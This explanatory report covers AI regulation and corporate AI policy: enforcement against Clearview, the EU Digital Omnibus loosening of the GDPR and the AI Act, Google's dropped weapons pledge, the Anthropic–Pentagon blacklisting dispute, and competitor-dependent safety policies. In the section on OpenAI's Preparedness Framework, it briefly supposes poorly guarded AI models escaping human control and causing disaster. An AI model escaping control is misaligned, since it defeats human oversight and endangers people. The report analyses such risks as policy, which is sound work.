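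The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled yet. Even if the Commissioner wins, the case goes back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified. Clearview says the accompanying order to delete British residents' data would put it out of business, presumably because a database of faces does not reliably show where each person lives.

### Clearview in Ukraine

In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, Clearview offered Ukraine free use of its system. The company had more than 2 billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network, and suggested using them to identify the dead and check people at roadblocks, Reuters reported. Ukrainian officials used the system to identify dead Russian soldiers and contact their families. By late 2023, more than 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian agencies had used it, according to *Time*.

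Many critics found Clearview's use in Ukraine harder to oppose than its other uses, though a false match at a wartime roadblock can get someone killed. The work in Ukraine also gave the company excellent publicity with other governments. Clearview already had about 3 billion pictures in January 2020, when the New York Times made its practices public, so the war does not explain why it collected them. Its early users included companies such as Walmart and Bank of America, because it was still looking for customers and had not yet settled on governments. Of the three companies, Clearview shows the least sign of a link to competition with China.

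### Collecting a fine abroad

A regulator can normally enforce a fine only where the company has money, property or staff. Clearview has none of these in the EU. Italy's regulator has asked the US Federal Trade Commission to help formally notify Clearview of its decision, and hopes that an American judge will then enforce it, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. This is unlikely, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines and no treaty obliges them to. The US government also has little reason to help, since federal agencies are among Clearview's customers.

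TikTok has offices in Ireland, which makes it easier for regulators to reach, but it can still resist them. The Irish regulator fined it €530 million in 2025 and prohibited it from transferring Europeans' data to China. TikTok went to court and was still sending data there in December 2025, according to the Berlin regulator's statement *TikTok muss Nutzer:innen über Datenübermittlungen nach China informieren* (BlnBDI, 2025). In June 2026 the Irish regulator was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling, according to *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (The Irish Times, 2026).

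Regulators have more success enforcing the rules against organisations in their own countries. In February 2021 Sweden fined its police authority 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without a proper legal basis. The fine was much smaller than the €20 million fines on Clearview, which had done far more, but the Swedish regulator could collect it without going through a foreign court. The Dutch authority has also warned Dutch organisations that they will face penalties if they use Clearview's system.

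American law has changed Clearview's conduct more than the European fines have. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their facial data without consent. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union under that law, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the United States. A later settlement would have given the people in the pictures a 23% share in the company, but a federal appeals court rejected it in July 2026 because the lawyers had not properly represented everyone involved, according to *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026).

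The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes and prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures. If the prosecutors act on it, Clearview's executives could be arrested when they travel to Europe.

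## The European Union's loosening of its data and AI rules

While national regulators were trying to collect their GDPR fines from Clearview, the European Union was preparing to relax the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed changes to the GDPR and to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The AI Act changes took effect in July 2026. The GDPR changes are still under negotiation in December 2026, because both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree to them.

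### The case for looser rules

The Commission asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, to examine why Europe's economy was falling behind. In *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), he argued that Europe had largely missed the digital revolution, and noted that about 70% of foundational AI models since 2017 came from the United States. He wrote that European limits on storing and processing data were expensive to comply with and made it harder to build large datasets for training AI. American companies could build such datasets themselves, and China could build them through its central institutions.

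Draghi criticised Europe's fragmented markets as well as its regulation, and called for at least €750 billion of additional investment a year. But changing laws is easier than finding that much investment. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* traces the Commission's proposals to his report and one by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to the AI Act. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause the month before. Governments were more cautious about privacy. In November 2025 most still refused to reopen the GDPR, although they would consider specific adjustments, according to Agence Europe's *General Data Protection Regulation European ministers discuss way forward for simplified application*. Washington also threatened tariffs over European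 technology rules. Chambers' *What is the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package* counts trade relations with the United States among the major reasons for the review.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of two bills, one amending the GDPR and other data rules and the other amending the AI Act. The table shows the four changes that matter most for AI. It draws on Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* for the GDPR rules and on later texts for the outcome.

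| Subject | Law before | Commission's proposal | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as personal data | information about anyone who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used | not personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person | Council keeps the definition but adds an article on coded data; under negotiation |
| Legitimate interest as a ground for training AI | possible, if the company proves its case each time | the GDPR would name AI as a legitimate interest | Council supports a weaker version; under negotiation |
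| Sensitive data, such as health or religion | banned, with no exception specific to AI | new exception for developing and operating AI | Council supports it with more safeguards; under negotiation |
| Duties for high-risk AI | from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products | once technical standards are ready, with final deadlines | adopted: from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Coded records and the definition of personal data

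Suppose a hospital pseudonymises patient records by replacing the names with code numbers. It sends the coded records to an AI developer but keeps the list that links the codes to the patients. The hospital can still identify every patient, but the developer may have no realistic way to do so.

In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that coded data can be personal for the sender without being personal for the recipient. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, which had sent coded comments from shareholders and creditors to a consultancy. The Commission wanted to write this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data and to decide, through secondary rules, when coded data stop being personal.

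Two bodies objected in February 2026: the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. According to Mondaq's *Europe Recalibrates* (2026), they thought that defining personal data by what it is not would increase legal uncertainty, and that the Commission should not have the power to decide the scope of data protection law. The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) pointed out in its *Omnibus Table GDPR* (2026) that people can often be identified by inference or by linking several datasets. The developer might recognise a patient from a rare disease and a home town, even without the hospital's list.

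The Council removed the new definition from its draft that month. But its final position, agreed on 21 October 2026, includes an Article 25a, under which the same data may be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains. So if the developer can't identify the patients, the GDPR would not apply to its use of the records. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the privacy group noyb expects that user IDs and IP addresses will regularly fall outside the law and that companies will largely decide for themselves whether their data are personal. Part of this loosening comes from the court's ruling and would remain even if Parliament rejected the article.

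### Training on ten years of public posts

Suppose a developer in Lyon wants to train a chatbot on ten years of public posts from a social network. In one post, a woman in Lisbon complains about a train strike and mentions that she has diabetes. The developer cannot realistically ask millions of people for consent, so it relies on legitimate interest, one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data.

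Under the current law it has to show three things:

1. Its interest is lawful, real and precisely defined. "Improving our products" is too vague, but a chatbot that answers travel questions in Portuguese might do.
2. It needs the posts for this purpose. If fewer posts would work as well, or posts without names, it must use those.
3. The woman's rights do not outweigh its interest. This depends partly on whether she could have expected such a use when she wrote the post, and on what the developer does to protect her.

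The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that an AI developer can meet these conditions and so train without consent, but regulators have to judge each case separately. Meta relied on this ground when it began training on adult Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after a court in Cologne refused to stop it.

The two proposed versions would change the developer's task in different ways. The table leaves out the second and third conditions, which both versions keep.

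| | Current GDPR | Commission's Article 88c | Council's Article 88 bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is building the chatbot a legitimate interest? | the developer must define and justify its interest | yes, by law | not by itself; the developer must still explain its interest |
| What if the woman objects? | she must give reasons based on her situation, and the developer may refuse on compelling grounds | the developer must stop using her data, whatever her reasons | as under the current GDPR |

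The Council's version is closer to the current law. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI* notes that the Council replaces the Commission's proposed unconditional right to object with the ordinary one. So the Council would require more of the developer before training but give the woman less power to refuse. Either right would help her little if she learned of the training afterwards, because deleting her post from the dataset does not remove what the model has learned from it.

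European Law Blog warns that if the law approves AI development in general, regulators may examine the other two conditions less carefully. It also notes that the clause covers the "operation" of AI as well as its development, so the clause could extend to what people type into a chatbot, including what they write about their friends. The Council has also added the interests of third parties, so a social network could rely on the clause when it passes its users' posts to a developer.

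The clause nearly disappeared during the negotiations. According to Agence Europe (2026), the Council explicitly opposed it in its April 2026 draft, and in May the clause appeared only in the explanatory notes. Ireland restored it in September, two months after taking over the Council's rotating presidency. Most American and Chinese AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which may have influenced its decision, but a majority of the other governments also had to agree.

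### The diabetes in the post

A stricter rule applies to what the post reveals about the woman's health. The GDPR forbids using data on health, religion, ethnic origin and similar matters unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. That might allow the developer to use her own post, but not a neighbour's post that mentions her illness.

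Under the Commission's proposal, the developer would have to try to keep such details out of its data and remove any it found. If removing them took disproportionate effort, the developer could leave them in but would have to prevent the chatbot from revealing them. The Council supports the exception with additional safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The exception would not apply to details that users give a chatbot while using it.

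Any collection of billions of posts almost certainly contains information about people's illnesses and beliefs. Developers train on such collections anyway, so the exception would legalise something that probably happens already. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

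The Union has already relaxed one rule on sensitive data. To check whether its software treats disabled people worse, a company needs to know who is disabled. Until July 2026, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data like this to find and correct bias. Other developers and organisations that use AI may now do so too, if it is strictly necessary.

### Simplification or weaker protection

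The Commission maintains that it is only simplifying the rules. The first recital on the GDPR in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) describes the changes as targeted and "preserving the same level of data protection". According to the official summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, simplification could save at least €1 billion.

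The Commission has a reasonable case on legitimate interest, since regulators and a court had already accepted it as a ground for training AI. The regulators' joint opinion favoured putting this ground into law if the Commission added safeguards. The Commission's case is less convincing for coded and sensitive data, because people would lose protection that the text of the GDPR now gives them.

Max Schrems, the chairman of noyb, calls the Council's position "digital expropriation". He considers the promised safeguards "decoration", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). This criticism is fair, because other articles of the GDPR already require companies to take protective measures. Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech* reports his argument that something illegal in a spreadsheet would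 become legal if an AI agent did it. This overstates the change, since the Council's text still requires a company to show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. His complaint that the text favours one technology is the same as Latvia's and is harder to answer.

Many companies and their supporters consider the reform too timid. Industry associations wanted more deregulation than the Commission proposed, according to the German news report *Datenschutz-Reform*. In June, after the Council had dropped most of the larger changes, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that what was left had moved into non-binding notes and the regulators' own guidance. In *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, Barczentewicz finds that guidance too vague for a business to know whether it complies, and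 would prefer binding rules from the Commission. The German government wants to exempt small firms and low-risk uses from the GDPR entirely, according to its comments in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026).

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position in October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany objected to new rules on cookies and had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the reform first, so its vote was not simply a vote for more privacy. Parliament has received more than 1,000 proposed amendments and expects to settle its position in February 2027. It cannot start negotiating with the Council until then, although the heads of government had asked for agreement by the end of 2026.

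### The delay for high-risk systems

The AI Act treats software as high-risk if, for example, it helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. Its provider has to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. The Commission proposed starting these duties only once technical standards were available. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the original duties would have applied.

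The official reasons, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), are that the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what was required. But someone rejected by hiring software in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original law promised.

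The delay can affect systems for longer than 16 months. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers a whole type or model, so a company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 can still sell the same system in 2029 without taking on the new duties. The original AI Act already contained the exemption, but companies now have 16 more months to qualify for it. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change.

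Parliament and the Council also made some rules stricter than the Commission had proposed. They banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*, the Commission had wanted to drop the requirement that companies register systems they had assessed as not high-risk despite their use in a sensitive field. The final law still requires companies to register these systems, but with less information.

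### What companies already have to follow

Much of the AI Act applies despite the delay:

| Since | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | bans on manipulative AI, social scoring, emotion recognition at work and untargeted collection of facial images, with some exceptions |
| 2 August 2025 | developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data |
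| 2 August 2026 | the Commission can fine those developers; chatbots must tell users that they are AI, and deepfakes need a label |
| 2 December 2026 | ban on AI for making sexual images without consent; older image and text generators must also mark their output |

The ban on collecting facial images matches Clearview's business almost exactly, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But such a fine would be as hard to collect as the GDPR fines.

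The Commission has a better chance of enforcing the rules against the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because they sell to European customers. It can demand documents, test a model and, if necessary, restrict it or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

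The law that delayed the high-risk duties also gave the Commission new powers. Its AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities previously shared much of this work, and some might have been more lenient towards companies based in their country.

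The training data summary may be the most useful of these duties for copyright owners, because British and Australian creators are still asking their governments for something similar. A developer's copyright policy must also respect owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. The Digital Omnibus leaves both duties in place.

### Competition with the United States and China

Draghi compared Europe's data rules with conditions in the United States and China, so the AI race was part of the Commission's reasoning from the beginning. The race probably explains the GDPR proposals better than the delay to the AI Act, since missing standards would have caused difficulties even if Europe had no rivals. The Commission was also cutting rules in general. The Digital Omnibus was the seventh in a series of simplification packages, and earlier ones covered subjects unrelated to the AI race, such as sustainability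 reporting and farming.

American companies may gain most from the GDPR changes, even if the Commission wants to help Europe catch up. Critics cited by The Paypers argue that few European companies have enough data and capital to compete with them. Google and Meta already hold decades of Europeans' messages, searches and pictures, while a European start-up would first have to collect its data. Clearer rules would also help Mistral and smaller European developers, but the changes do nothing to close the gap in data or money.

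Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights, interviewed in Clubic's *EDRi*, says the Commission has never really shown that the problems come from the laws rather than from poor enforcement. The interviewer cited noyb's claim that some Commission departments had five working days to review more than 180 pages. According to noyb, the Commission also used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights. The British government, by contrast, had to publish an impact assessment of its copyright plans.

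## Companies' own limits on weapons, surveillance and unsafe release

A company can drop a promise not to build weapons by editing a web page, as Google did in February 2025, whereas loosening the GDPR takes long negotiations. Such promises matter because few laws specify which military or police work an AI developer must refuse, or when a model is too dangerous to release.

### Google's pledge

In 2017 Google began using AI to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter the following spring, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and in June 2018 published AI principles with a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". The list included weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google could still sell surveillance tools that respected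 those norms, and it said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Google removed the list from its website in February 2025 (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). According to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), the new principles instead promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", all of which a company can provide while still building a weapon.

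When reporters asked about the change, Google referred them to a blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president. The two wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom and respect for human rights. The post did not mention the old promises (Fortune, 2025), so it did not explain why democracies needed Google to drop them. The 2018 list already allowed the company to sell democracies cloud computing, translation software and cyber defence.

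Parul Koul, a Google engineer who led the Alphabet Workers Union, objected that the company had not consulted its employees or the public. Amnesty International called the decision shameful. Human Rights Watch warned that AI makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for battlefield decisions, and said the change showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

Google also had commercial reasons to drop its pledge. In 2018 it had withdrawn from the competition for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. By early 2025 its American competitors were open to military work. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and that November Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and Anthropic began offering them Claude through the defence contractor Palantir. In July 2025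 the Department of Defense awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Competition for American military customers explains the timing of Google's decision better than competition with China, which already existed when Google made the pledge.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic accepted military work but kept two limits, which led to a dispute in 2026 with the Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the Trump administration). Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal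 autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and cannot alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The Pentagon had no recorded objection at first, and after 18 months of vetting it cleared the company to support top secret projects.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the Pentagon's three million staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop these two. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that could disappear as models improve.

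He objected to mass surveillance because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency lawfully buys records of phone movements from a data broker. Analysts could once study only a few of the people in those records, but a language model could help compile a profile of everyone in them. A contract that permits every lawful use would permit such profiling.

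Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set out the opposite view in his January AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He wrote that military AI is a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as people intend. He ordered officials to add "any lawful use" wording to all contracts for AI services within 180 days. The strategy is good evidence that rivalry between states influenced this demand, although it refers to adversaries without naming China. In the same passage, Hegseth attacked diversity policies and "social ideology", which have nothing to do with foreign adversaries.

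The Pentagon also had an argument that does not depend on a race, which is that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful equipment. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to rely on such a call. But the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

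### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom someone could sabotage or spy on military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because using the Act would imply that the military needs a product the label would mark as too dangerous to use. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

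The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March he formally applied the label under two laws. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the step unprecedented. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

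In a four-page memo, Michael justified the designation by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also complained that the company had been hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access a model it had already delivered, and the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hidden.

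The government also kept trying to work with the company. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. Competition with foreign adversaries may explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude without limits, but it hardly explains the punishment. A government that believes speed wins has little reason to deprive its own forces of a model that Hegseth himself credited with "exquisite capabilities".

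### What competitors accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard a few days before the deadline. Annett and Giordano describe plans to use xAI's model, Grok, on classified and unclassified military networks.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Anthropic's two limits covered the same subjects, but OpenAI allowed all lawful purposes and relied mainly on existing law and Pentagon policy to define what was forbidden. After public criticism, it added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Amodei, who had just lost the customer to OpenAI, told his staff that the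 safeguards were "safety theater". The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The table compares the courts' rulings, using National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* for the second.

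| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| What the government must fear | sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | the same kinds of acts, or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | yes | no |
| Why the government acted | to punish Anthropic for its public criticism | because of a contract dispute |
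| Result | designation unlawful | designation upheld, 2–1 |

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the majority's view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

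The appeals ruling is more serious for companies with ethical limits, because under it the government can act against a company just for refusing. If Lin is right that the government was punishing criticism, a company might keep its limits by staying quiet about them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

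For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, and Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once" to put contractors that rely on Claude at risk.

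Michael defended the label again on 20 November. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two limits in Lin's findings. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so the blacklisting has not crippled it, though a smaller company might not have survived.

### Safety promises that depend on competitors

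Developers have also promised to hold back models that are dangerous in anyone's hands, such as those that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic have made parts of these promises depend on what other developers do.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm the facts, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the other developer's.

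This makes sense for some dangers, such as terrorism, because a terrorist needs only one unguarded model and a second adds little. It makes less sense for dangers that arise separately in each model. Suppose that every poorly guarded model has a 2% chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster, independently of the others. Five such models create a risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, so each developer that lowers its safeguards adds almost as much danger as the first. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out lowering safeguards in such cases, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

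Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this the most significant update so far. The table summarises the main changes, based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In the table, "highly capable" roughly means able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers or to double the pace of AI progress.

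| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a dangerous level of capability | no training or release without adequate safeguards | Anthropic follows its own plans, publishes the risks and judges whether the benefits justify them |
| Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | the same | it delays until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has a significant lead |
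| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | the same | it matches or exceeds them, and delays until it can |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | the same, with an exception in a footnote | no duty to delay, though it may |

Anthropic still promises to keep its current protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do. A footnote in its older policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer reached the same level of capability, so the old promise was less absolute than both Anthropic and its critics now suggest.

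Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it loosened its promise because of competition it expected.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and some of the strictest security measures, including protection against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for a single company. The second reason links the change to rivalry between states, but only indirectly. An executive was blunter about commercial competition, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing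 ahead", as Semafor reports.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. This is a strong objection, because a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company. Under the new policy, the duty to delay ends when Anthropic loses its lead, which is when the formal race model would predict the greatest pressure to cut safety.

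Anthropic can fairly answer that admitting the problem is better than leaving a promise in place that it expects to break. Its new commitments could also help if competitors made similar ones, since each would then have to match the others' safeguards. But Anthropic wants strong evidence about all of its close competitors before it has to do so, and if every developer waits for such evidence, none will have to match the others.

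Anthropic published the new policy on the day Amodei met Hegseth. The policy made the company's safety promises depend more on its competitors, but it did not affect the two military limits, which Anthropic kept despite pressure from the Pentagon. There is no sign that the Pentagon caused the change.

### Limits in China

Chinese developers have made safety promises too. In May 2024, Zhipu, now called Z.AI, signed international commitments in Seoul to define which risks would be severe enough to stop it from developing or releasing a model. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed an industry association's commitments on testing, security and transparency. Neither set of commitments requires companies to refuse military customers.

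DeepSeek briefly had such a limit. The licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that does not restrict how people use the software, so anyone could use R1 in a weapon without breaking DeepSeek's terms. The MIT licence is very common, and DeepSeek probably chose it to spread the model widely. There is no evidence that the army asked for the change.

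After reviewing research papers, patents and procurement records, Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military bodies were seeking to use DeepSeek's models in drones and for planning. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used these models. Such records are better evidence of what an army wants and tests than of what works in the field.

Chinese police use facial recognition widely, and companies such as CloudWalk supply it. Public exposure has occasionally led a company to limit its products. In December 2020 the research group IPVM found that Alibaba's cloud business offered software that could identify Uyghur faces. Alibaba said it was dismayed and that it had removed ethnic labels from its product. The criticism came mainly from abroad, where Alibaba has investors and customers, so it would put less pressure on a company that sells only to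 Chinese police.

No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused the armed forces or sued over such a demand, but they may not all cooperate willingly. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a company that objected would have good reason to do so in private. The US government also tried to force Anthropic to give way, but Anthropic was able to publish its refusal and win in one court. The Chinese government has itself accepted some limits. In November 2024, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

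### "If we refuse, someone worse will do it"

Google's appeal to democracies and Anthropic's reason for revising its safety policy both resemble an old argument for taking part in something harmful:

1. If we refuse, someone else will do it.
2. They will do it with less care or for worse purposes.
3. If we take part, we can reduce the harm.
4. Refusing would do no other good.
5. Taking part therefore causes less harm than refusing.

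Events mostly support the first premise for military contracts. Palantir and others continued the work on Project Maven after Google left, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. But replacing a supplier takes time. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and relied on it in a war.

The second premise depends on who the replacement is. OpenAI replaced Anthropic, and it at least addressed the same two dangers. Google's reference to democracies suggests that the worse party is China, but Chinese companies were not competing for Pentagon contracts. Google's refusal could help China only if it left the American military with worse technology, which is less likely if another American company can easily do the work. A company therefore cannot consistently argue both that its refusal would change nothing and that refusing would let China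 win.

The premise is more plausible for the release of dangerous models. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards. But an American company that pauses will usually fall behind other American companies first.

Anthropic's experience gives some support to the third premise. By working with the Pentagon, it kept two limits in place for about two years, though it could not check whether the military observed them. Its influence ended when the Pentagon wanted the limits removed. A supplier that is never willing to leave has little to bargain with, so a company that always follows this argument gives up much of the influence the argument relies on.

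The fourth premise is the weakest. Anthropic's refusal brought the Pentagon's demand to public attention and into court, and OpenAI strengthened its own contract when people compared the two companies. The refusal also hurt more than Anthropic, because it led to an appeals ruling that other suppliers may now fear. Google's protesters in 2018 did not stop Project Maven, but they won a public promise that lasted more than six years.

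Even if all four premises were true, they would only show which choice causes less harm. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether that settles what a person should do. He imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a more enthusiastic colleague will take it. Williams thought George need not treat his deepest convictions as just one more item in the calculation. A company with shareholders probably cannot have convictions in this sense, but Anthropic made a similar claim in court when it said that dropping its limits would erode "the very purpose for which our company was founded".

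## What happens when national rules differ

Governments that consider forbidding a practice face the argument that someone else will do it anyway, because companies can move it to a country that allows it. Two theories predict opposite results. In a race to the bottom, companies go where the rules are loosest, and governments weaken their own rules to keep them. In the Brussels effect, which the law professor Anu Bradford named in 2012, companies follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, because leaving that market would lose them too much revenue and one standard is cheaper to run than several.

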